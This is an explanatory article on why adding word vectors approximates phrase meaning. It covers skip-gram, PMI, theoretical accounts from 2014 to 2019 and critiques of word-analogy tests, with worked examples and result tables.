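# Additive compositionality of word vectors

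## Word vectors and the 2013 finding that they can be added

Many programs that process language represent each word by a word vector, a list of several hundred numbers learned from text. Additive compositionality is the property that the sum of some words' vectors lies close to the vector of their combined meaning. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, reported this property for vectors they had trained at Google. Adding the vectors of "Russia" and "river", number by number, gave a vector close to that of "Volga River", and adding "Germany" and "capital" gave one close to "Berlin". The model had been trained only to predict which words occur near each other. Ten years later, the paper won the Test of Time award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023, *Announcing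 the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*).

This property would be useful in practice because most phrases are too rare for a program to learn a vector for them directly. Tian, Okazaki and Inui (2015), in *The Mechanism of Additive Composition*, found about 16,000 words that occur more than 200 times in the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words of text. Those words could form some 256 million two-word combinations, but only 46,000 two-word combinations occur that often. If adding word vectors produces good phrase vectors, a program can get vectors for the rest with little extra computation.

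### Words and the company they keep

Word vectors rest on the distributional hypothesis that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Tian and colleagues trace this idea to Zellig Harris in 1954. The simplest way to use it is to choose some context words and count how often each one appears near the word of interest. *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition* (Mitchell and Lapata, 2008) illustrates the method with made-up counts for the context words "animal", "stable", "village", "gallop" and "jockey", which give "horse" the vector (0, 6, 2, 10, 4) and "run" the vector (1, 8, 4, 4, 0).

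To compare two such vectors, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) and |u| is the length of u. For "horse" and "run", the dot product is 96 and the lengths are about 12.5 and 9.8, so the cosine is about 0.78. Doubling every count for "horse" would not change the cosine, because cosine similarity ignores length. This is useful because a word should not look different in meaning just because it is more common.

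Raw counts have another problem. Words like "the" occur near everything, so a high count with "the" carries little information. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the count with what chance predicts:

PMI = ln [ p(both words together) / (p(one word) × p(other word)) ]

If two words occur near each other 80 times in a text, but their separate frequencies predict 10, their PMI is ln(80/10) ≈ 2.08. PMI is 0 when words co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative when they co-occur less often.

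### Skip-gram

The 2013 vectors come from skip-gram, one of the models in Google's word2vec software. For each word in a text, skip-gram assigns probabilities to the words that might appear nearby. Training then adjusts the vectors to make the words that actually appear there more probable, without keeping a table of counts.

Every word in the basic model has two vectors. Its word vector, w, serves when the model predicts that word's neighbours. Its context vector, c, serves when the word is itself the neighbour that the model is predicting. The probability of finding the word with context vector c near the word with word vector w is

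p(c | w) = exp(w · c) / Σ exp(w · c′)

where the sum runs over the context vectors c′ of all words in the vocabulary. Mathematicians call this function the softmax: exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. A large dot product between w and c means a likely neighbour. Words with similar neighbours therefore tend to end up with similar word vectors, even if they never occur together.

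The denominator is slow to compute because it has one term per vocabulary word, often between 100,000 and 10 million terms, and training would need to compute it repeatedly. Mikolov and colleagues used two methods that avoid computing it.

Negative sampling swaps the prediction for an easier task, telling a real neighbour from k randomly drawn words. For each real pair the training procedure raises the value of

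ln σ(w · c) + Σ ln σ(−w · cᵢ)

where c₁ to cₖ are the context vectors of the random words, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This pushes the dot product up for the real neighbour and down for the random ones. The authors found 5 to 20 random words useful for small training sets, and as few as 2 to 5 enough for large ones.

Hierarchical softmax instead places all the words at the tips of a branching tree, and the model predicts a neighbour through a series of left-or-right choices on the way from the root to that word. A vocabulary of 692,000 words, the size that the authors had for their news corpus, then takes around 20 choices instead of 692,000 scores. (One side effect will matter below: with this method the forks of the tree have vectors, and the words no longer have context vectors of their own.)

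### Adding vectors before 2013

Researchers had been adding word vectors for years by 2013. Latent semantic analysis (LSA) starts from a table of how often each word occurs in each paragraph of a large text, and compresses the table so that each word has a vector of a few hundred numbers. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, represented a whole passage by the average of its words' vectors. The average is the sum divided by the number of words, so it points in the same direction as the sum and gives the same cosine similarities.

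Landauer and Dumais give the example of a sentence about a baseball player catching a "high fly". The vector of "fly" alone had a cosine similarity of 0.69 with "insect" and only 0.02 with "ball". The average of the sentence's word vectors had a similarity of 0.17 with "insect" and 0.37 with "ball", although "ball" does not occur in the sentence. Landauer and Dumais supposed that the unwanted parts of the words' meanings point in unrelated directions and cancel out, leaving the common topic. Foltz, Kintsch and Landauer (1998), in *The measurement of textual coherence with latent semantic analysis*, used LSA to measure how coherent a text is. In an early version of that work, which Landauer and Dumais describe, the researchers took four versions of a short text about the heart and used averaged vectors to compute the similarity of each sentence to the next. The results had a correlation of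 0.93 with how well readers had understood each version, though four texts are too few to give that number much weight.

One weakness of adding word vectors is that the sum does not depend on word order, so "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" get the same vector. Landauer, in *On what Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA/LSI) does and doesn't do*, calls the assumption that a passage means the sum of its words an "extreme simplification".

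It was also unclear whether addition was the best simple way to combine vectors. In 2008, Mitchell and Lapata tested it on short sentences whose verb changes meaning with the subject. For example, "the fire glowed" is closer in meaning to "the fire burned" than to "the fire beamed", but "the face glowed" is closer to "the face beamed". Forty-nine volunteers rated the similarity of such pairs, and the researchers compared their ratings with the similarities produced by different ways of combining the noun and verb vectors. Addition had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with the ratings and gave the fitting and unfitting verbs the same average similarity. Multiplying the vectors entry by entry reached 0.17, while the volunteers' agreement with one another was only 0.40.

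A larger comparison came out less lopsided. Mitchell and Lapata (2010), in *Composition in Distributional Models of Semantics*, used pairs of two-word phrases and two types of vector. With vectors built from neighbouring words, multiplication won again:

| | Adjective–noun | Noun–noun | Verb–object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour vectors, addition | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Neighbour vectors, multiplication | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
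| Topic vectors, addition | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Topic vectors, multiplication | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

Topic vectors record how strongly a word belongs to each of 100 automatically found topics. Most of their entries are close to zero, and multiplying by a number near zero gives a result near zero, so multiplication loses a lot of information. Addition did as well as multiplication or better on these vectors. Which operation works depends on what the numbers in the vectors represent.

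Mitchell and Lapata's 2010 finding that multiplying vectors worked better than adding them does not conflict with the 2013 finding that addition works, and the two may well be the same effect. Each entry in their neighbour vectors was a ratio, the probability of a context word near the given word divided by its probability in the text overall. PMI is the logarithm of this ratio, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so multiplying two of their vectors entry by entry is equivalent to adding the corresponding PMI vectors. Their scores do not carry over to PMI vectors, however, because they computed cosines on the ratios rather than the logarithms. Skip-gram's dot products are also on a logarithmic scale, because the formula exponentiates them to get probabilities.

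### The evidence in the 2013 paper

Apart from the two examples in its introduction, the paper's direct evidence for additive compositionality is one table. It has five sums and, for each, the four closest words or phrases (the odd spellings are in the original):

| Sum | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech + currency | koruna | Check crown | Polish zolty | CTK |
| Vietnam + capital | Hanoi | Ho Chi Minh City | Viet Nam | Vietnamese |
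| German + airlines | airline Lufthansa | carrier Lufthansa | flag carrier Lufthansa | Lufthansa |
| Russian + river | Moscow | Volga River | upriver | Russia |
| French + actress | Juliette Binoche | Vanessa Paradis | Charlotte Gainsbourg | Cecile De |

Most of these results are impressive. But "Russian" plus "river", nearly the same sum as the main example in the introduction, is closer to Moscow than to the Volga. CTK is the Czech news agency, which presumably appears in financial news, but it is not a currency. The words nearest a sum seem to be ones that occur alongside both of the added words, which is a looser relation than matching their combined meaning.

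The authors also chose these five examples as illustrations, and they give no accuracy score for sums on these or any larger set. They claim only that addition "can often produce meaningful results". The words "Russian" and "river" are missing from the list of words closest to their sum, though one would expect to find them there. Two vectors of equal length at right angles each have a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with their sum, and more if they are similar to begin with. The authors probably removed the input words from the lists, as they say they did in their analogy test.

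The table's caption identifies the model only as "the best Skip-gram model." Elsewhere in the paper, the best model is one that the authors trained with hierarchical softmax on about 33 billion words, with 1,000 numbers per vector and the entire sentence as context, so the table most likely comes from that one. This was a very large training run for its time. The amount of text affected accuracy, which fell from 72% to 66% on the authors' test of phrase analogies when they cut the text to 6 billion words.

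That 72% is easy to mistake for a score of additive compositionality, and it isn't one. It measures analogy arithmetic, which uses subtraction as well. To answer "Spain is to Madrid as France is to what?", one computes

w(Madrid) − w(Spain) + w(France)

and looks for the closest word vector, which in this case is that of "Paris". The subtraction is meant to isolate the relation between a country and its capital, so that adding "France" yields the French one. A plain sum such as "Germany" plus "capital" contains no pair of words from which to extract a relation; it just puts two words together. The phrase test had 3,218 questions of the analogy type, such as which hockey team belongs to Toronto if the Montreal Canadiens belong to Montreal. (Later researchers found weaknesses in this kind of test, but at least it was a test.)

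### Phrases that do not add up

Mikolov and colleagues acknowledged that addition has limits. "Air Canada" is an airline, and no natural combination of the meanings of "air" and "Canada" gives an airline. "Boston Globe" is a newspaper, not a globe. They treated each such phrase as a single token and let skip-gram learn a vector for it from the words around it, rather than trying to improve the arithmetic.

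To find the phrases they scored every pair of adjacent words a and b:

score = (count(a b) − δ) / (count(a) × count(b))

Word pairs that scored above a threshold became single tokens. The discount δ keeps out pairs of very rare words that occurred together by chance. If δ is removed and the score is multiplied by the number of words in the text, the result is the ratio whose logarithm is PMI, computed for adjacent words. The procedure turns "New York Times" into a single token but leaves "this is" as two words. Running it two to four times with a falling threshold allows longer phrases to form from shorter ones.

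The finding about sums also depends on treating phrases as single tokens. "Volga River" can be the closest neighbour of a sum only because it has its own vector. The 2013 paper presents the two methods as complementary ways to represent longer pieces of text, with addition for phrases whose meaning follows from their parts and single tokens for those whose meaning doesn't.

### Addition as AND

Why should a sum work at all? The paper's answer takes one paragraph and starts from the softmax formula. Taking logarithms on both sides gives

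ln p(c | w) = w · c − ln Z(w)

where Z(w) is the denominator, which is the same for every possible neighbour c. So the dot product is the log probability of a neighbour, up to a constant. Now put the sum of two word vectors, w₁ + w₂, into the formula where a single one used to be. The dot product splits:

(w₁ + w₂) · c = w₁ · c + w₂ · c

The log probabilities add, then, and adding logarithms means multiplying the probabilities themselves:

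p(c | w₁ + w₂) ∝ p(c | w₁) × p(c | w₂)

(The sign ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1".) The paper compares this product to the logical AND. A context word is probable only if both words predict it, because one low probability makes the product low.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the language has only four context words, all equally common, and that "Russian" and "river" predict them as follows:

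| Context word | Near "Russian" | Near "river" | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volga | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| parliament | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| fishing | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| violin | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The probability of "Volga", the shared context, rises from 0.4 to 0.64, while "parliament" and "fishing", which only one of the words predicts strongly, fall to 0.16. Averaging the two columns of probabilities would have left "Volga" at 0.4. Adding PMI values gives the same result as the first calculation. "Volga" has a PMI of ln(0.4/0.25) ≈ 0.47 with each word, so the sum is 0.94, and 0.25 × exp(0.94) ≈ 0.64.

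The example made the four words equally common for simplicity. In real text, nearly every word predicts "the", so the plain product includes the frequency of "the" twice, once for each word in the sum. Adding PMI values avoids this problem because PMI already divides out that frequency. The derivation is also exact only for the full softmax, which took too much computation to train. The table probably came from hierarchical softmax, where adding two word vectors multiplies the odds at each fork of the tree. This still favours what both words predict, but the resulting distribution is not quite the same.

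The 2013 paper makes a bigger leap at the end of its argument, where it reasons that if "Volga River" often shares a sentence with "Russian" and "river", the sum of the vectors of those two words will be close to the vector of "Volga River". The product shows that "Volga River" is a likely neighbour of the sum, but in the softmax model that is a fact about its context vector, and the table is about word vectors. For the word vector of "Volga River" to lie near the sum, the words found around "Volga River" must be distributed roughly like the product, and vectors that predict similar neighbours must lie close together. Both conditions are plausible for Russian rivers, but the paper proves neither, and the first fails for "Boston Globe".

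## Explanations of why sums work, 2014 to 2019

Between 2014 and 2019, several groups of researchers tried to prove when a phrase's own word vector lies near the sum of its words' vectors. The 2013 paper had not proved that it does. The later proofs are about how often words occur together, so the first question is how trained vectors relate to those frequencies.

### What negative sampling learns

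Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg settled it in 2014, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*. They proved that negative sampling reaches its optimum when, for every word and every context word,

w · c = PMI(w, c) − ln k

where k is the number of random words per real neighbour. A single pair of words is enough to see why. Write x for the dot product w · c. Training presents the pair as a real one in proportion to p(w, c), and as a random one in proportion to k p(w) p(c). The quantity to maximise for this pair is therefore

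p(w, c) ln σ(x) + k p(w) p(c) ln σ(−x)

Its slope is zero when p(w, c) σ(−x) = k p(w) p(c) σ(x). Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = exp(x), this means that exp(x) = p(w, c) / (k p(w) p(c)), and taking logarithms gives x = PMI − ln k. Two words that occur together eight times as often as chance predicts have a PMI of 2.08, so with k = 5 their ideal dot product is 2.08 − 1.61 = 0.47.

This derivation lets every dot product take its best value regardless of the others, which real vectors can't do. If each vector has 300 numbers, every row of the table of dot products is a mixture of the same 300 basic rows. A PMI table for 100,000 words has no such simple structure, so an exact fit would in general take about as many dimensions as there are words. Skip-gram finds a compressed approximation instead. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, deal with this by assuming that the compression roughly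 preserves sums. (There are smaller problems too. The result assumes that random words come up in proportion to their frequency, whereas word2vec uses adjusted frequencies, and PMI is minus infinity for two words that never occur together.)

### Contexts that two words share

Tian and colleagues set out to bound the error of additive composition. They gave each two-word phrase its own vector, based on the words around the whole phrase, and compared it with the average of the two words' vectors. The vectors were uncompressed, with one entry per context word. Each entry was a function of that context word's probability, such as its logarithm, shifted so that the entries centred on zero. They scaled the vectors so that phrase vectors had an average length of 1.

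Take "tax rate". When "rate" stands next to "tax", the words around it are almost the same as the words around the phrase. The contexts of "rate" are thus a mixture of the phrase's contexts and others. Let π₁ be the share of occurrences of "rate" that are not next to "tax", and π₂ the share of occurrences of "tax" that are not next to "rate". In a large enough corpus,

w(rate) ≈ (1 − π₁) w(tax rate) + π₁ w(rate elsewhere)

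w(tax) ≈ (1 − π₂) w(tax rate) + π₂ w(tax elsewhere)

Both vectors contain w(tax rate), so averaging preserves it. The two "elsewhere" vectors come from separate parts of the text, and Tian and colleagues assume that they are unrelated, which puts them roughly at right angles. The average of two such vectors has a length of only 0.71, so the unshared contexts partly cancel while the shared ones reinforce each other. The bound that follows is

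distance ≤ √[ (π₁² + π₂² + π₁π₂) / 2 ]

It is 0 if the two words never occur apart, 0.61 if each occurs without the other in half of its occurrences, and 1.22 if they almost always occur apart.

At this end, the bound guarantees nothing, because a vector of length 1 is also 1.22 away from the average of two others when all three are at right angles. Most phrases are near this end, including "Russian river", since each word mostly occurs without the other. Tian and colleagues present their bound as support for using sums on rare phrases, but the guarantee is weakest for rare phrases made of common words. Sums may well work for these phrases, because "river" has similar neighbours whether or not "Russian" comes before it. But the proof doesn't use this similarity and assumes only that the correlation isn't negative.

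The guarantee is strong for two words that hardly ever occur apart, but the reason has little to do with meaning. "Hocus" and "pocus", for example, each have nearly the same neighbours as "hocus pocus", so their average does too.

Tian and colleagues checked the bound on about 45,000 word pairs from the British National Corpus. It held when they built the vectors from logarithms or square roots of the probabilities, but failed with raw probabilities. Raw probabilities gave a smaller average error, but the resulting vectors agreed much less with human judgements of similarity, so a low average error on observed phrases is a poor reason to choose a method.

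They then compressed the vectors to 200 numbers each. The bound still largely held for vectors compressed with singular value decomposition, a standard technique that minimises the squared error of the compressed table. It did not hold for vectors from skip-gram with negative sampling, the kind that had prompted the question of why sums work, or for vectors from GloVe, a method that fits dot products to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts. The researchers had expected this, because both methods put less weight on rare context words, which matter most in their proof.

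Tian and colleagues used the reasoning about shared contexts to make sums sensitive to word order. They labelled each context word as near or far, counting positions differently for the first and second word of a phrase, so that the labels match only when the words are in the right order. With these vectors, "pose problem" was close to "arise dilemma", and "problem pose" was close to "difficulty cause".

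### Paraphrases and word frequency

Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram*, asked which single word could stand in for a set of words. They define a paraphrase as the word whose neighbours are distributed most like those found where all the words of the set occur together. To compare two distributions P and Q, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(c) ln [ P(c) / Q(c) ]

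The divergence between P and Q is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. P(c) is p(c | w₁, w₂), the probability of finding c near both words, and Q(c) is p(c | w\*), its probability near the candidate w\*. The paraphrase is the candidate with the smallest divergence.

Skip-gram gives no direct estimate of p(c | w₁, w₂), because it learns only from pairs of words. Gittens and colleagues therefore assume conditional independence: once the context word c is known, the presence of one word does not change the probability of the other. In symbols, p(w₁, w₂ | c) = p(w₁ | c) p(w₂ | c). Bayes' rule then gives

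p(c | w₁, w₂) ∝ p(c | w₁) p(c | w₂) / p(c)

For m words, the divisor is p(c) to the power m − 1. Basic skip-gram treats a word's neighbours as independent, so the assumption is true within the model for sets that fit its context window. It is often false of real text, where, for instance, seeing "New" near "mayor" makes "York" far more likely.

The formula differs from the AND product of the 2013 paper only in the division by p(c). To see what the division does, take the four-word example again, but let "Volga" make up 40% of all text and the other three words 20% each. (It is an absurd language, but the arithmetic is the same.)

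| Context word | Share of text | Product | Product ÷ share | Correct distribution | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volga | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| parliament | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| fishing | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| violin | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

"Volga" has a probability of 0.4 near "Russian", near "river" and everywhere else, so neither word is evidence for it. The plain sum still raises this probability to 0.64, because it counts the word's general frequency twice. The correct figure is 0.47, which is higher than 0.4 only because "violin" becomes less likely.

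Which vector should the paraphrase have, then? Setting the slope of the KL divergence to zero gives the general rule of Gittens and colleagues:

Σ p(c | w\*) c = Σ p(c | w₁, w₂) c

In words, the average context vector near the paraphrase must equal the average context vector near the whole set. On the left side of the equation, w\* is inside the softmax, so one generally has to solve for it numerically, and the solution is not the sum.

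If all words are equally frequent, however, p(c) is the same for every c and cancels in the rescaling. This leaves p(c | w₁, w₂) ∝ exp((w₁ + w₂) · c), which is exactly the distribution that the softmax assigns to the vector w₁ + w₂. The divergence is zero, so the sum is the paraphrase. The paper's full title, "Skip-Gram − Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity", summarizes the theorem. The vocabulary rarely contains a word whose vector is exactly w₁ + w₂, so in practice one takes the word at the smallest angle to it.

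"Zipf" in the title refers to Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. Real frequencies are far from equal, as Gittens and colleagues acknowledge. In the 2013 paper, Mikolov and colleagues made them more even in training by discarding many occurrences of the most common words, and accuracy on analogy questions improved. Gittens and colleagues cite that paper in their defence as having found that more even frequencies make sums capture meaning more accurately, but it doesn't show this improvement for sums.

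### Sums of PMI and their errors

Allen and Hospedales avoid the equal-frequency assumption by working with PMI. They also object that negative sampling doesn't learn the softmax probabilities on which Gittens and colleagues rely. PMI equals ln [ p(c | w) / p(c) ], so it already includes the division by p(c). In the example, "Volga" has a PMI of 0 with both words. "Parliament" and "fishing" each have ln 2 with one word and −ln 2 with the other, so their totals are also 0. The total for "violin" is −2 ln 2 ≈ −1.39. Multiplying each word's share of the text by the exponential of its total gives 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.05, the same numbers as dividing the product by the share. PMI values can therefore be added whatever the word frequencies are.

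Conditional independence becomes an error term instead of an assumption. For two words and any candidate w\*,

PMI(w\*, c) = PMI(w₁, c) + PMI(w₂, c) + ρ(c) + σ(c) − τ

where

- ρ(c) = ln [ p(c | w\*) / p(c | w₁, w₂) ]
- σ(c) = ln [ p(w₁, w₂ | c) / (p(w₁ | c) p(w₂ | c)) ]
- τ = ln [ p(w₁, w₂) / (p(w₁) p(w₂)) ]

The first term, ρ, is the paraphrase error, which is zero for a perfect paraphrase. The other two make up the dependence error. σ measures how much the two words depend on each other near a given context word, and τ measures how much they depend on each other in the text as a whole. In the example, the paraphrase is perfect and the words are conditionally independent, so only τ = ln 0.85 ≈ −0.16 remains, where 0.85 is the total of the "Product ÷ share" column. Each PMI value of the paraphrase is therefore about 0.16 higher than the corresponding sum. For "Volga", the difference is ln(0.47/0.40)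 ≈ 0.16.

The equation is an identity that follows from Bayes' rule, so it holds for any words, including "Boston", "globe" and the newspaper name "Boston Globe". Unless the errors are small, it does not explain why sums work, and one might expect the dependence error to be large for words that form a natural phrase. On this point the theory seems to contradict that of Tian and colleagues, in which sums work best when the words rarely occur apart.

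Accounting for vector length resolves the contradiction. If two words occur only together, each has the same PMI vector as the phrase, and their sum is exactly twice the phrase's vector. The dependence error is then as long as the phrase vector, but it lies along the same line. Averaging the word vectors, as Tian and colleagues do, removes this error, and it does not affect cosine similarity. The error's direction therefore matters as well as its size when finding the nearest word.

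Negative sampling adds another error by making each trained dot product too low by ln k. Dot products with a sum of m word vectors are therefore too low by m ln k, while those with the target's vector are too low by only ln k. Even if the target is a perfect paraphrase of independent words, its dot products differ from the sum's by (m − 1) ln k. For two words and k = 15, this difference is 2.71, equivalent to a fifteenfold difference in how often words occur together. Allen and Hospedales found that such shifts are sizeable compared with typical PMI values. In *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (2021), Naito, Yokoi and colleagues later confirmed that the error matters in practice and reduced it by subtracting the frequency-weighted average vector from every vector.

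The weakest step in Allen and Hospedales's argument is the one from PMI vectors to trained word vectors. A least-squares compression preserves sums exactly, but skip-gram's compression is not linear, and they assume rather than prove that it comes close enough. Compression can also create false positives because it discards most of the dimensions. If the error lies mainly in those, a sum can end up near a word that is not a paraphrase.

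### From sums to analogies

If sums work, analogy arithmetic follows in two lines. Suppose that "king" is a paraphrase of "man" and "royal", and "queen" a paraphrase of "woman" and "royal":

w(king) = w(man) + w(royal)

w(queen) = w(woman) + w(royal)

Subtracting the first line from the second and rearranging gives w(queen) = w(king) − w(man) + w(woman). Gittens and colleagues point out that "royal" has dropped out, so the relation doesn't need a word of its own. This helps with relations that no single word names, such as the one between "walk" and "walked".

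Allen and Hospedales make an even weaker assumption, that the words found near both "king" and "woman" are distributed like those found near both "man" and "queen". Each side of the analogy has two words, so the ln k errors cancel. The dependence errors also cancel if "king" and "woman" depend on each other about as much as "man" and "queen" do, and in the same way. Analogy arithmetic can therefore be accurate even where plain sums are not, so success on analogies is weak evidence for additive compositionality.

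The word-frequency factor 1/p(c), which distinguishes the general rule of Gittens and colleagues from addition, also cancels in analogies because it occurs once on each side. On this theory, making frequencies more even should help sums but do little for analogies, so the analogy gains in the 2013 paper do not support the equal-frequency theorem.

As evidence, Allen and Hospedales calculated the errors for king − man + woman on text8, a small corpus taken from Wikipedia. The total error was smallest for "queen", as they expected, but this is a single, famous analogy. A wider test is difficult because "king" and "woman" seldom occur within a few words of each other, so the distribution of words near both is hard to estimate. Other researchers attempted one later.

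### Other theories

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2016), in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings*, assume that a slowly drifting topic vector generates the text and that word vectors are spread evenly in all directions. Gittens and colleagues object that the model assumes the geometry of the vectors from the start. Allen and Hospedales object that it treats word vectors and context vectors as equal, which real PMI tables rule out.

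In *Additive Compositionality of Word Vectors*, Seonwoo, Park and colleagues (2019) object to the assumption that all words are equally frequent and prove additivity under conditions they consider more realistic. Allen and Hospedales had already dropped that assumption earlier the same year, but their result includes error terms.

In *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018) assume that the dot products fit the PMI table exactly. In a revised version, they also assume that context vectors are scaled copies of word vectors. An analogy then holds if and only if PMI(x, y) + ln p(x, y) is the same for all its word pairs and some geometric conditions are met. Allen and Hospedales consider this quantity poorly motivated, and their objection to equal word and context vectors also applies to scaled copies.

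Under this last theory's assumptions, rarer words have longer vectors, so the sum of "the" and "apple" is closer to "apple" than to "the". Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as a reason to add vectors, since rare words usually carry more information. They couldn't test it with word counts, because a sum is not a word that occurs in texts. Many users first scale all word vectors to the same length, which removes the effect.

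## Tests and criticism of vector arithmetic, 2014 to 2021

Scaling all word vectors to length 1 also makes it easier to see what vector arithmetic computes. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that analogy arithmetic then amounts to adding and subtracting three cosine similarities. Take the question "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?" The program computes w(England) − w(London) + w(Baghdad) and looks for the word x with the highest cosine similarity to the result. The dot product of x with this vector splits into three dot products, and between vectors of length 1 a dot product is a cosine. The length of the combined vector is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The winner is therefore the word with the highest value of

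cos(x, England) − cos(x, London) + cos(x, Baghdad)

The right answer is Iraq, but the arithmetic gives Mosul, another Iraqi city. With uncompressed vectors of PMI values, the similarities are:

| Similarity to | Mosul | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| England (added) | 0.031 | 0.049 |
| London (subtracted) | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| Baghdad (added) | 0.244 | 0.206 |
| Total | 0.244 | 0.217 |

"Iraq" is more similar to "England" than "Mosul" is, presumably because both are countries. But the similarities to "England" and "London" are so small that the similarity to "Baghdad" determines the answer. Skip-gram vectors gave the same wrong answer.

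Levy and Goldberg proposed multiplying and dividing instead:

cos(x, England) × cos(x, Baghdad) / (cos(x, London) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. This rule compares ratios, so Iraq's 58% lead over Mosul on "England" outweighs Mosul's 18% lead on "Baghdad", and Iraq scores higher, 0.259 to 0.236.

They tested both rules on two sets of word vectors built from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. Skip-gram with negative sampling produced one set. The other contained pointwise mutual information (PMI) values, with negative values set to zero and a separate entry for each context word at each nearby position. The test questions came from the Google test, which has 19,544 questions about 14 relations, and the Microsoft test, which has 8,000 questions about grammar.

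| Rule | Vectors | Google test | Microsoft test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Skip-gram | 62.7% | 54.0% |
| Additive | PMI | 45.1% | 29.0% |
| Multiplicative | Skip-gram | 66.7% | 59.1% |
| Multiplicative | PMI | 68.2% | 56.8% |

With the multiplicative rule, the PMI vectors do about as well as skip-gram. Levy and Goldberg conclude that the regularities are already present in the co-occurrence counts and that skip-gram preserves them. That seems right, but only the additive rule is vector addition, and under that rule skip-gram leads by 18 to 25 percentage points. Compressing the counts seems to make the regularities easier to recover by addition.

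### When one word dominates a sum

The same algebra works for a plain sum. With vectors of length 1, the word closest to "Russian" plus "river" is the one with the highest value of

cos(x, Russian) + cos(x, river)

A word can score well here by being very similar to one of the two words and hardly similar to the other. If "Moscow" had similarities of 0.7 and 0.1 (invented numbers), it would beat a river with 0.35 and 0.4. This may be why Moscow came ahead of the Volga in the 2013 table, but that is only an inference, since the table doesn't give the separate similarities. The same effect appears in Levy and Goldberg's data. Even when "London" is left out and only "England" and "Baghdad" are added, Mosul still scores higher, by 0.275 to 0.255.

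Levy and Goldberg call this "soft-or" behaviour. Both this description and the 2013 paper's claim that addition works like AND are correct, because they are about different dot products. The AND argument is about dot products between word vectors and context vectors, where one very low probability is enough to rule out a context word. The search for the closest word compares word vectors with one another, and there a poor match does little to lower a candidate's score because its cosine is near zero.

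### What the analogy test measures

Levy and Goldberg found that skip-gram solved far fewer analogies when they searched by the direction of the offset alone, although analogy arithmetic is usually presented as evidence that a relation corresponds to a fixed direction. To find "Iraq", for example, they looked for the word whose offset from "Baghdad" was most nearly parallel to w(England) − w(London). Accuracy fell from 62.7% to 14.5% on the Google test and from 54.0% to 9.3% on the Microsoft test. They explain that this search ignores distance, so for "man is to woman as king is to what?" it tends to return feminine words that have nothing to do with royalty.

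If the direction alone finds so few answers, much of the standard method's accuracy must come from something else. Most researchers had excluded the three words in the question from the possible answers. When Linzen (2016) allowed them in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the closest word was the starting word ("Baghdad" in the example) in 93% of cases and the word in the place of "England" in another 5%, so the arithmetic alone almost never reached the right answer.

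A person would rule out those words too, as Linzen concedes. But with the starting word barred, the next closest word is often just its nearest neighbour, and this may happen to be correct. He therefore compared the full method with simpler ones on skip-gram vectors trained with a window of five words on each side:

| Method | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full arithmetic | England − London + Baghdad | 60% |
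| Plain sum | England + Baghdad | 31% |
| Nearest neighbour | Baghdad | 24% |

For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone was right 70% of the time. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave the correct plural in 45% of cases. If the offsets are consistent, reversing the questions should make no difference, but accuracy on well-known capitals was 90% when finding the country from its capital and 53% when finding the capital from its country.

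In this comparison, the plain sum of "England" and "Baghdad" scores only 7 points higher than "Baghdad" alone, while also subtracting "London" adds another 29. So most of analogy arithmetic's advantage over its nearest-neighbour baseline depends on the subtraction, which plain sums lack.

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, repeated the exercise on a harder test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has about 98,000 questions covering 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. GloVe vectors answered 26.1% of the questions correctly under the usual convention of excluding the question's own words as answers, and 6.0% when those words were allowed. Accuracy also depended heavily on the cosine similarity between the starting word and the correct answer. It was 1.3% where the similarity was below 0.1 and 85.5% where it was between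 0.8 and 0.9.

(The convention can also hurt. In "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", it bars the correct answer.)

Rogers and colleagues also showed how much the result depends on the example pair. They asked for the counterpart of "marry" using ten different pairs of verbs with and without "re-". Only "apply" and "reapply" led to "remarry". "Acquire" and "reacquire" led to "fiancée", and "engage" and "reengage" to "eloped". The vectors still contained some of the information. A method that trains a classifier on many example pairs, then searches for a word of the right class close to the starting word, answered 44.3% of the questions correctly, and allowing the question's own words as answers made almost no difference. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared the offset model with people's judgements of how similar two relations are,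 and found that it captured some relations better than others.

### Weak but real directions

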